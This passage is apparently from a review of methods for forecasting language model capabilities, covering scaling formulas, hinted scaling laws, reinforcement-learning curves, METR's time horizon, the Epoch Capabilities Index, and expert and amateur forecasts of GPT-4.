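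This formula resembles the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's programming results, but OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on separate problems, whereas Krajewski's group took the logarithm of the average score. Under the group's method, a problem that no small model can solve does not make the result infinite, so the forecaster can keep the whole benchmark, provided the small models solve enough of the other problems.

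The Apple researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a fixed mixture of web text, code and mathematics, using 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. Errors on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible formula, which allows the curve to bend once, had an average error of 2.5 points, but it was more accurate on half the benchmarks.

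In a separate comparison, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. The researchers fitted every method only to their own small runs, whereas Meta had also used stronger models to estimate the top of the S-curve. The comparison therefore does not show that Meta would have done better with a direct formula.

Krajewski and colleagues also made forecasting easier by fitting only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They found that forecasts are reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. Changing the training data can also remove the trend. When they trained the same kind of models only on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, while eight other tasks still followed the formula well.

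### Tasks that do not follow a simple curve

These results come from benchmarks on which the models were improving. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how common that is, using 46 tasks from a scaling-law study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) showed a smooth relation between loss and score that became a straight line after a simple transformation. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

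Tasks outside the 39% may still be possible to forecast. A task with a sudden jump might fit an S-curve, and a different test of the same skill might follow a more predictable trend. The figure also depends on which tasks and models are included. But it does show that reporting a method's success on a few predictable benchmarks can be misleading, because a forecaster choosing a new task does not know in advance whether it will be predictable too.

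Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change the conclusion. The researchers compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to do much better at a given loss. A model trained on little code has a high loss on code, but it is not necessarily worse at continuing everyday descriptions. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, switching from C4 to code reversed which group seemed to do better at a given loss.

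Lourie, Hu and Cho then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found three on which the trends clearly differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first group's results but improved smoothly in the second's. The groups had set up the test differently, and one offered fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, showed a trend in the first group's models but not in the second's, because the second group's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

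### Learning the shape of the curve from other models

If no single formula fits every task, a program might learn from examples how scores change during training. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on the published histories of 144 training runs, which covered six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 collections of training data. For a new run, the network receives the scores from the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to individual tokens, and predicts the remaining scores.

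On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve fitted to each task. The S-curve had an advantage, because the researchers gave it the true loss at every later point in the run. The test included models with up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different design from any in the training examples. When the researchers withheld 13 tasks from the network's training, it still predicted performance on them better than S-curves fitted to those tasks.

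About 90% of the improvement came from learning from earlier score histories, and the rest came from the token probabilities. The network also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, close to the intended 80%. Few other methods in this field include an estimate of uncertainty.

But the developer can make this forecast only after starting the run and using a fifth of its compute. That is still early enough to stop a run heading for a poor or worrying result. Given the first 20% of two runs, the network correctly identified which would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curves.

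### Why the results seem to disagree

A developer could read these studies as showing that benchmark scores are predictable to within 2 points or that most tasks are unpredictable. They asked different questions:

| Method | What it predicted | How far ahead | What stayed fixed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps (OLMo ladder) | 8 tasks | About 100 times the ladder's compute | Recipe and data | Up to 2 points on four tasks, 6.9 on the rest |
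| Direct formula | 12 benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times the largest small run | Recipe, data, tokens per parameter | 2.0 points |
| Neural network | 66 tasks | The last 80% of a run | The run itself | 2.0 points |

The reanalysis of 46 tasks is not in the table because it classified the shapes of curves and did not measure forecasting errors. A task can fail its test and still have a small error in points if scores on the task hardly change. On SocialIQA, which tests everyday social reasoning, Hu and colleagues found that always guessing the average score from other runs gave an error of only 2.4 points. On MMLU, the same method was off by 3.9 points and the fitted S-curve by 3.6. A forecast can therefore be within 3 or 4 points and still give the developer almost no information about the particular model. Their neural network was off by 2.0 points on MMLU, which was a real improvement.

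How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. A forecast over a factor of 6.7 covers little more than one year's growth in frontier compute, which Epoch AI estimates at fivefold a year. Meta's forecast extrapolated much further, but for only one benchmark. The Delphi tests show that errors can grow several times larger over the last tenfold increase, even in forecasts of loss.

Much of the disagreement also comes from the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on the link between loss and ability, which holds only for models trained on the same data. A company that changes its data therefore has to train a new series of small models before it can make a forecast.

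### Measuring abilities that small models barely have

All these methods work poorly when every small model fails at the task, a situation safety forecasters often face. Researchers have tried to detect progress that these failures hide by sampling repeatedly from the models, training them further or giving them hints.

Repeated sampling can measure success rates that are too low for an ordinary test to detect. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, which first appeared in 2023, Shengding Hu and colleagues had models attempt each problem until they succeeded. A model that needs 10,000 attempts on average has a success rate of about 0.01%. Before training a 2.4-billion-parameter model, they used these measurements from small models to predict its HumanEval results almost exactly.

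The number of attempts needed rises quickly as the ability gets weaker. Measuring a success rate of 0.01% to within about 20% requires around 25 successes, which takes about 250,000 attempts on a single problem. That is practical only where a program can check the answers, as it can for short pieces of code.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data from the task they wanted to forecast. With more task data, models began to succeed at a smaller size. The researchers modelled how this threshold changed with the amount of data, then extrapolated to models with no fine-tuning on the task. In the best cases, they could predict whether a model with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. The method requires training examples for the task, which a developer might not want to create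 for a dangerous capability.

The newest approach makes the questions easier. The largest Delphi model, whose loss Marin had predicted to within 0.2%, scores 25.9% on GSM8K, while those trained with less than 10²² FLOP score 2% or less. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary S-curve fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP predicted a score 13 points too low for the largest model. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

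The researchers gave the small models partial solutions and measured how much their scores rose. They found that more help has a similar effect to more compute, so a tester can use one to learn about the other. In an invented example, half a hint helps as much as ten times the compute:

| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint | Half a hint | Full hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 10²¹ | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |

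Without hints, the two models score so low that a forecaster could hardly tell them apart. With hints, the scores follow a clear pattern in which each step to the right has the same effect as one step down. A full hint raises the score as much as 100 times the compute, so a model trained with 10²³ FLOP and given no hint should match the 10²¹ model with a full hint, at 50%. The actual method fits one S-shaped surface to the scores for every combination of compute and hint, then uses the no-hint part of that surface. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention a similar finding from board games, where Andy Jones showed in 2021 that a larger board shifted the curve relating compute to skill without changing its shape.

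The experiments tested three kinds of hint. One shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with random words hidden. Neither helped the weakest models much. Delphi models below 10²² FLOP got at most 12% of the problems right even after seeing the full solution with only the final answer removed. In the third method, a stronger model that can see the solution influences the weak model's choice of each word. With this method and models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP, the forecast for the 10²³ FLOP model was within 3 points.

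Noise in the small models had a large effect on these forecasts. The researchers trained extra Delphi models from different random seeds and averaged the scores at each size. Their forecasts for the largest model, made from different sets of small models, were then off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 10.2 points when they used only the original seed at each size. A developer that trains one small model per size to save money may therefore get much less accurate forecasts.

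Hints also helped with released models that had already been through post-training. The researchers used smaller Qwen and Gemma models to forecast the scores of the largest models in each family on AIME, a mathematics contest, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Across these forecasts and those for Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In the most extreme case, an S-curve fitted without hints to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted a score near 100% for a model that scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

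The comparison favors the method. For the main results, the researchers chose combinations in which some models scored zero and others did not, which are the cases an ordinary curve predicts least accurately. They also already knew the large models' scores when they developed the method. The next test should be a forecast registered before the model is trained.

Hints require correct solutions with readable reasoning, so nobody could write one for an ability that no person or model yet has. They suit forecasts of when a model will solve problems that people can already solve. Many dangerous capabilities are of this kind. For example, experts already know how to break into a test network. The researchers suggest giving a model the first part of a successful attempt at such a task and letting it finish, but they have not tried this for safety tests.

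### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Most of these experiments predict what a model can do after pre-training. Developers then improve the model by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Krajewski and colleagues warn that later training can change benchmark scores in ways their formula does not cover. A forecaster therefore needs a separate scaling law for reinforcement learning.

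Khatri and colleagues proposed one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), after experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPU-hours). They found that a model's pass rate on held-out problems follows an S-curve as reinforcement learning continues:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Researchers can rarely measure the floor that pre-training loss approaches, but in reinforcement learning the pass rate can visibly level off within a single run.

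In their longest experiment, on a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The pass rate followed the forecast closely. A similar test on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, extended the curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Both extrapolations are short compared with the 300-fold one for Delphi. As with Hu's neural network, the developer must also have trained the model for some time before making the forecast.

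An early forecast would be much less certain. Suppose two methods start from a pass rate of 20% and both have B equal to 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half its gain after 5,000 hours. The other has a ceiling of 80% and reaches half its gain after 7,500 hours. After 500 hours, their pass rates are 23.6% and 23.8%, too close to tell apart. After 100,000 hours, they are 58% and 76%. Khatri's group found that real training methods differ in their ceilings, so a developer cannot safely choose between them on early results alone.

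The held-out problems in these tests came from the same collection of mathematics problems as the training problems. Scores on AIME also rose as training continued, but an accurate curve for one kind of problem does not show how much a model will improve at another. A developer worried about cyberattacks would need to know how much training on ordinary programming improves a model's ability to break into systems, and could not learn this from a curve fitted to programming problems.

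Some newer work tries to judge a model's prospects before reinforcement learning begins. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, *Before They Can Solve*, a 2026 study by Tan Yu and colleagues, tests pre-trained models that almost always fail at long programming tasks. The researchers start each model partway through a successful attempt and see whether it can continue. They use the results to rank the models by their likely performance after post-training. A developer can use such a ranking to choose which model to train further, but not to predict the score it will reach.

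## Trends across released models

Researchers who cannot afford to train a series of models can study the thousands that developers have already released. These cover a much wider range of compute than any one series, but they differ in data, design and post-training, so a forecaster has to find a pattern that holds despite those differences. Some researchers relate ability to training compute, while others relate it to release date, as in the best-known charts of AI progress.

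### Fitting one curve to many families

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI pooled models from eleven families, fitted curves relating benchmark scores to training compute, and extended the curves to models with ten times as much compute. Forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, were off by 6 percentage points on average, while forecasts for single BIG-Bench tasks were off by 18 points, though still better than chance. As with GPT-4's exam results, the average was easier to predict, but someone worried about a dangerous capability usually wants to know about a few particular tasks.

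Pooling models in this way assumes that the same compute produces the same ability in every family. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) dropped that assumption in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 pre-trained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Using principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise correlated measurements, the researchers replaced the eight scores with three factors that kept about 97% of the variation. One factor, a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80%. The other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

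Within each family, the general factor rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). The line's slope and height differed between families. The researchers then fitted one S-curve for all families, relating the factors to the score on a new task.

In an invented example with a single ability factor S, the S-curve is accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(5 − 2S)):

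| Training compute (FLOP) | Family A: ability | Family A: accuracy | Family B: ability | Family B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.0 | 5% | 0.5 | 2% |
| 10²³ | 2.0 | 27% | 1.5 | 12% |
| 10²⁴ | 3.0 | 73% | 2.5 | 50% |

The two families follow different curves when accuracy is plotted against compute, but all six models lie on one curve when accuracy is plotted against ability, so a forecaster has six points to fit instead of three. Family B needs about 3.2 times as much compute as family A to reach the same ability. Ruan and colleagues use such ratios to express any model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

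To test the method, they fitted curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They chose tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Forecasts based on the ability factors were much more accurate than those based on compute, and often showed where scores would rise sharply even when the weaker models were barely above chance. They also predicted GPT-4's results on two benchmarks for agents, which are models that take a series of actions to complete a task, using only models that had scored at least 10% lower than GPT-4.

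In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues registered their curves for future models. By September they had checked them against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the curves still predicted the scores well. This is better evidence than a fit to old data, but each forecast started from the new model's scores on other benchmarks, which nobody has before training. To forecast a planned run, a developer would first have to predict the model's ability from compute, using the line that relates the two in its own model family. That is feasible when the developer repeats an earlier recipe at a larger size, but a new recipe has no such line yet.

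### The best score that a given budget has bought

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how high a model can score after post-training, given its pre-training compute. It draws on about 5,000 existing results and 2,400 new ones for open-weight models released between 2022 and March 2026.

For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve that about 98% of models fall below. The fitting procedure penalises a curve 49 times as heavily for being a point too low as for being a point too high, which pushes it up towards the best results without letting a few freak scores decide its position. At 10²⁴ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the limits were:

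| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed difficult tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard contest mathematics | 53.9% |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

To see whether the limits were stable, the researchers divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a curve to each period and tested it on models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. Newer models exceeded the old limit more often than intended on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, IFEval. The limits also mostly held for the 2,400 additional models, except in mathematics, where progress came mainly from models with the most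 compute.

These tests are fairly lenient because they counted how many models exceeded the limit, but not by how much. On this measure, a flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The tests between periods also covered only the range of compute that both periods shared, so they support using the limits for a new model similar in size to those in the data, but not for a much larger one.

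A limit is also not a forecast of one run's score, because most models score below it, some far below. If someone finds a better training recipe, Zhang and colleagues would detect the change only when new models started to exceed the curve.

### Why equal compute gives unequal scores

Post-training explains much of the difference between models with the same pre-training compute. Zhang and colleagues found that pre-trained models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, so post-training added little, but that the models were far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval.

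The researchers also estimated that the limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, and from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, between the earliest and latest models in their data. A figure like the 53.9% above soon goes out of date when the limit rises this fast. Post-training produced only part of the gain, because developers also began to train small models on much more text, which takes more compute.

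Some models have also had more practice than others at the kind of question in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in their 2024 paper, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from contamination because the model need not see any of the actual test questions. A developer might add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data. The researchers found that newer models outscored older ones trained with the same compute on both MMLU and GSM8K. When they gave every model the same extra practice before testing it, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared and apparent jumps in ability faded. Part of a rising trend in scores can therefore reflect more practice at the kind of question being tested.

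Zhang and colleagues looked for a related effect by comparing models' scores on an older mathematics test with their scores on AIME 2025, whose questions became public in February 2025. Models released after that date did slightly better on AIME 2025 than expected from their scores on the older test, but with 90 models the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15).

Developers can also improve a model after training it, by changing how it works on a problem. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) compares such techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a search tool raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and a model without the tool would need five times the training compute to reach 50%, the tool's gain is five.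 Most of the techniques reviewed had gains of more than five, and some more than 20. Where a technique needed extra training, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from published results and did no experiments of their own. Each figure applies to particular tasks, so a forecaster can't multiply the gains of several techniques together.

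Reasoning models have since made inference-time compute, the computing a model uses while answering, much more important. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it reported that the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on that year's AIME and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. The same trained o1 model scored 83% when the most common of 64 answers was taken, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 answers. Tools can also raise scores, as with OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved 92.7% of AIME 2025 without tools and 99.5% when it could run Python code.

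Forecasters can sometimes predict such gains, but only if they have results from models that already use the technique. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves to weaker models' GSM8K scores with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the curves predicted stronger models' scores well. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning grew more with model ability than the benefit of also sampling five answers and taking the most common.

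### METR's time horizon

Forecasters can relate ability to release date without separating these causes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposed the most widely used measure for this purpose, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The model itself usually takes much less time.

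METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers then run the model six times on each task, check for cheating, and fit a curve:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. In practice, a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always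 succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using models that were at the frontier when they came out. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), METR reported an R² of 0.98 for the fit. This is less impressive given how widely the horizons range, from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 180 times as long. Over such a range, individual models can be off by a factor of two without reducing R² much.

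The growth rate depends on the period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's estimates, with 95% confidence intervals, for the expanded set of tasks METR introduced in January 2026. Faisal (2026) reports the most recent figure, from METR's November 2026 update, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
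|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within the interval for the trend since 2023, so it is not clear evidence of a further acceleration. The choice of rate still makes a large difference to forecasts. Under the three rates, a horizon of 12 hours would grow to about 44, 83 or 121 hours after a year.

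### When models outgrow the tasks

To measure a model's horizon well, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The 95% interval around the model's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, stressed how noisy the estimate was. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

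METR is least certain about the lengths of its longest tasks. In January, it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. But people had been timed on only five of those 31, and most of the other lengths were estimates (METR, 2026). Small decisions in the analysis also matter more for long time horizons. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction reduced some recent horizons by up to 20%.

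The doubling time is more dependable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line on a log scale without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it did.

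The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's data, found that the two are closely related overall, but that among tasks of two to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for models. A small improvement in a model could therefore move its time horizon through most of that range, which would look like rapid progress on the chart.

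The data also do not show which curve to extend. METR prefers an exponential because it fits better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because METR has seen no sign of the slowdown that an S-curve would require. But the first half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so a good fit so far cannot rule out a later ceiling. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compared several growth curves, including one with a ceiling, and concluded that the data were not enough to distinguish them.

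METR added much longer tasks for its November update, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Faisal reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The update also includes tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

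The measure may also be less informative for longer tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that a month-long software project can usually be split into pieces that different people do in parallel, while an hour of debugging cannot. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, a model that can reliably do two-week tasks might handle projects of almost any length. A forecaster who extended the horizon trend to year-long projects could then predict that ability later than it arrives.

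### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI deals with outgrown tests by linking many benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* places models on a single scale, even when they have not taken the same tests. It started from a method that resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is:

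score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 150 and 170, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. A model with an ability of 160 should score 73% and 27%. Epoch can work backwards from a large table of real scores to estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. Old benchmarks are useful for ranking weak models and new ones for ranking strong models, so Epoch needs models tested on both to put them all on the same scale.

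In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 points a year before. In a later analysis of four measures, it linked the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, since developers cannot use reinforcement learning on them as easily. Epoch AI's method for detecting an acceleration assumes that the trend changed on a single date, but it acknowledges that a real change might be more gradual.

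In November 2026, Epoch began to estimate the index with a Bayesian model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. Perfect scores are still a problem because no finite ability gives an expected score of 100% in the formula above, so an analyst has to replace 100% with a slightly lower score. With a slope of 0.1, using 99% puts a model 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while using 99.9% puts it 69 points above. Results on harder benchmarks limit the effect, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the choice of replacement still affects the new index.

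An extra point on the index also has no fixed practical meaning. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A doubling of the time horizon at least means that models can do longer tasks. To learn what a 10-point rise in the index means for a specific ability, such as carrying out cyberattacks, a forecaster needs a second curve relating the index to that ability.

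### Forecasting agents from the calendar

Pimpale and colleagues tested this kind of two-stage forecast in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They compared six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to earlier models and testing it on later ones. For their main forecasts, they used a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons judged by people, then used that rating to predict its benchmark score.

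"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by the start of 2026, the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and that agents with little special preparation would solve 54%. The paper said these forecasts might be too low because its method left out recent gains from inference-time compute. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest published score at the time. The forecast for the best agents was about six points too high, which is a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead.

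The same approach can predict a time horizon from other test scores. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) forecast a time horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos before METR had measured it. METR added the model to its chart a month later, but its warning about measurements above 16 hours made the forecast hard to check.

### Why the date does not determine the next run

A trend based on release dates leaves out the compute, data and post-training that a developer chooses for a training run. It gives the same forecast for two models due for release on the same day, even if one will be trained with ten times as much compute.

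Extending the trend also assumes that the industry will keep adding compute and improving algorithms at the same pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 2025 estimate that 46% of the growth in time horizons came from better algorithms and the rest from more compute. If that share applies to the trend since 2023, the time horizons of a developer's models would grow about 2.4 times a year instead of 6.9 if its compute stayed the same. The trend line alone doesn't show how much each factor contributed, because compute and algorithms improved together throughout the period.

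METR's trend line is also fitted to models that were at the frontier when they were released. It leaves out most releases and any training run that a developer abandoned because the results were poor. A company that uses the line to forecast its next model assumes the model will be among the best in the world.

Even a model that reaches the frontier can fall far from the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months later. A doubling time of 131 days implies a horizon of about 7.5 hours for the new model, but METR's estimate was 12 hours. The interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR could not tell whether Opus 4.6 was above the trend or on it. Claude Fable 5.2 also did better than expected in November 2026, when it scored a record 174 on Epoch's index. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026)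 in *The Epoch Brief*, the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted a lower score.

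## Forecasts by experts, crowds and amateurs

People outside the AI companies also forecast what new models will do, using published results and their own judgement. They rarely know how much compute or data a planned model will get, so most predict the best score any developer will have reached by a certain date. The forecasters include specialists, paid crowds and hobbyists, and several groups have made enough predictions for others to check their accuracy.

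### The bar exam, "within the next 0-18 months"

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, Bommarito and Katz tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022). With the best prompt and settings they tried, it answered 50.3% of the questions correctly. In many states, a candidate needs roughly 60% on this half to be on course to pass. Bommarito and Katz thought it "quite possible" that a model would pass "within the next 0-18 months". Less than three months later, GPT-4 scored 75.7%.

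GPT-4 already existed when Bommarito and Katz made this forecast, and they cited anecdotes about it, so the forecast was not made before training. They also gave no probability, and their 18-month window allowed many outcomes.

Their optimism came partly from the model's second choices. When they asked GPT-3.5 to rank its top three answers, the right one was in the first two 71% of the time, which they compared with 50% for guessing. That baseline is too low, because a model that gets 50.3% right with its first choice and then picks at random from the other three options would have the right answer in its top two about 67% of the time. When GPT-3.5's first choice was wrong, its second was right about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The second choices showed somewhat more knowledge than the model's score did, but they were weak evidence that it was close to passing.

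Bommarito and Katz had worked on related problems for two decades, and GPT-3.5 still did much better than they had expected.

### An amateur's forecast of GPT-4

A month before GPT-4's release, McAleese (2023), in *GPT-4 Predictions*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, tried to work out its abilities from public information. The forecast for MMLU took four steps:

1. McAleese guessed that OpenAI had used 2,000 to 15,000 Nvidia A100 chips for one to six months. The median estimate was 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
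2. Sam Altman had said that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, so McAleese assumed the same 175 billion parameters. For a model of that size, the Chinchilla results suggested about 4 trillion tokens of text.
3. Putting those numbers into the Chinchilla formula gave a loss of 1.87.
4. McAleese calculated the losses of five earlier models in the same way, fitted a straight line relating them to the models' MMLU scores, and extended the line to 1.87. This gave a score of about 79%.

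McAleese forecast that GPT-4 would score 79.4%, and it scored 86.4%. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* calls the forecast fairly accurate because the 7-point miss is only 8.1% of the true score. A commenter objected that the forecast implied 20.6% wrong answers when GPT-4 gave only 13.6%, so McAleese had predicted about 50% more errors than occurred. The commenter's measure is more useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model, because near the top of the scale a small change in the score can mean a large proportional change in how often the model fails.

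McAleese had also underestimated GPT-4's compute about fourfold, judging by Epoch AI's later estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This error alone is enough to explain the miss. That much compute could, for example, train a model with 300 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.83 under the same formula. On McAleese's line, lowering the loss by 0.01 adds about 2 points to the score, so the forecast would have been about 88%.

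Such a close match is partly luck. The line is based on only five models, and it reaches a score of 100% at a loss of 1.77, although the formula's minimum loss is 1.69. But the calculation suggests that McAleese mainly lacked a number that OpenAI knew before training.

The retrospective also concludes, by circular reasoning, that the forecast of GPT-4's loss was fairly accurate. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's loss on ordinary text, so McAleese estimated it at 1.85 by working backwards from the MMLU score, using the same five models. Comparing 1.85 with the forecast of 1.87 therefore only repeats the MMLU comparison in different units. The only loss OpenAI published was for computer code, about 1.2 bits per word, which the retrospective converts to 1.73 natural units instead of the correct 0.83.

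The formula and the Chinchilla score date from March 2022, and the PaLM score from April, so these predictions could not have been made with this method in early 2021, as McAleese thought. By McAleese's estimate, GPT-4 trained for four to seven months, so the method became available at about the time the training run began.

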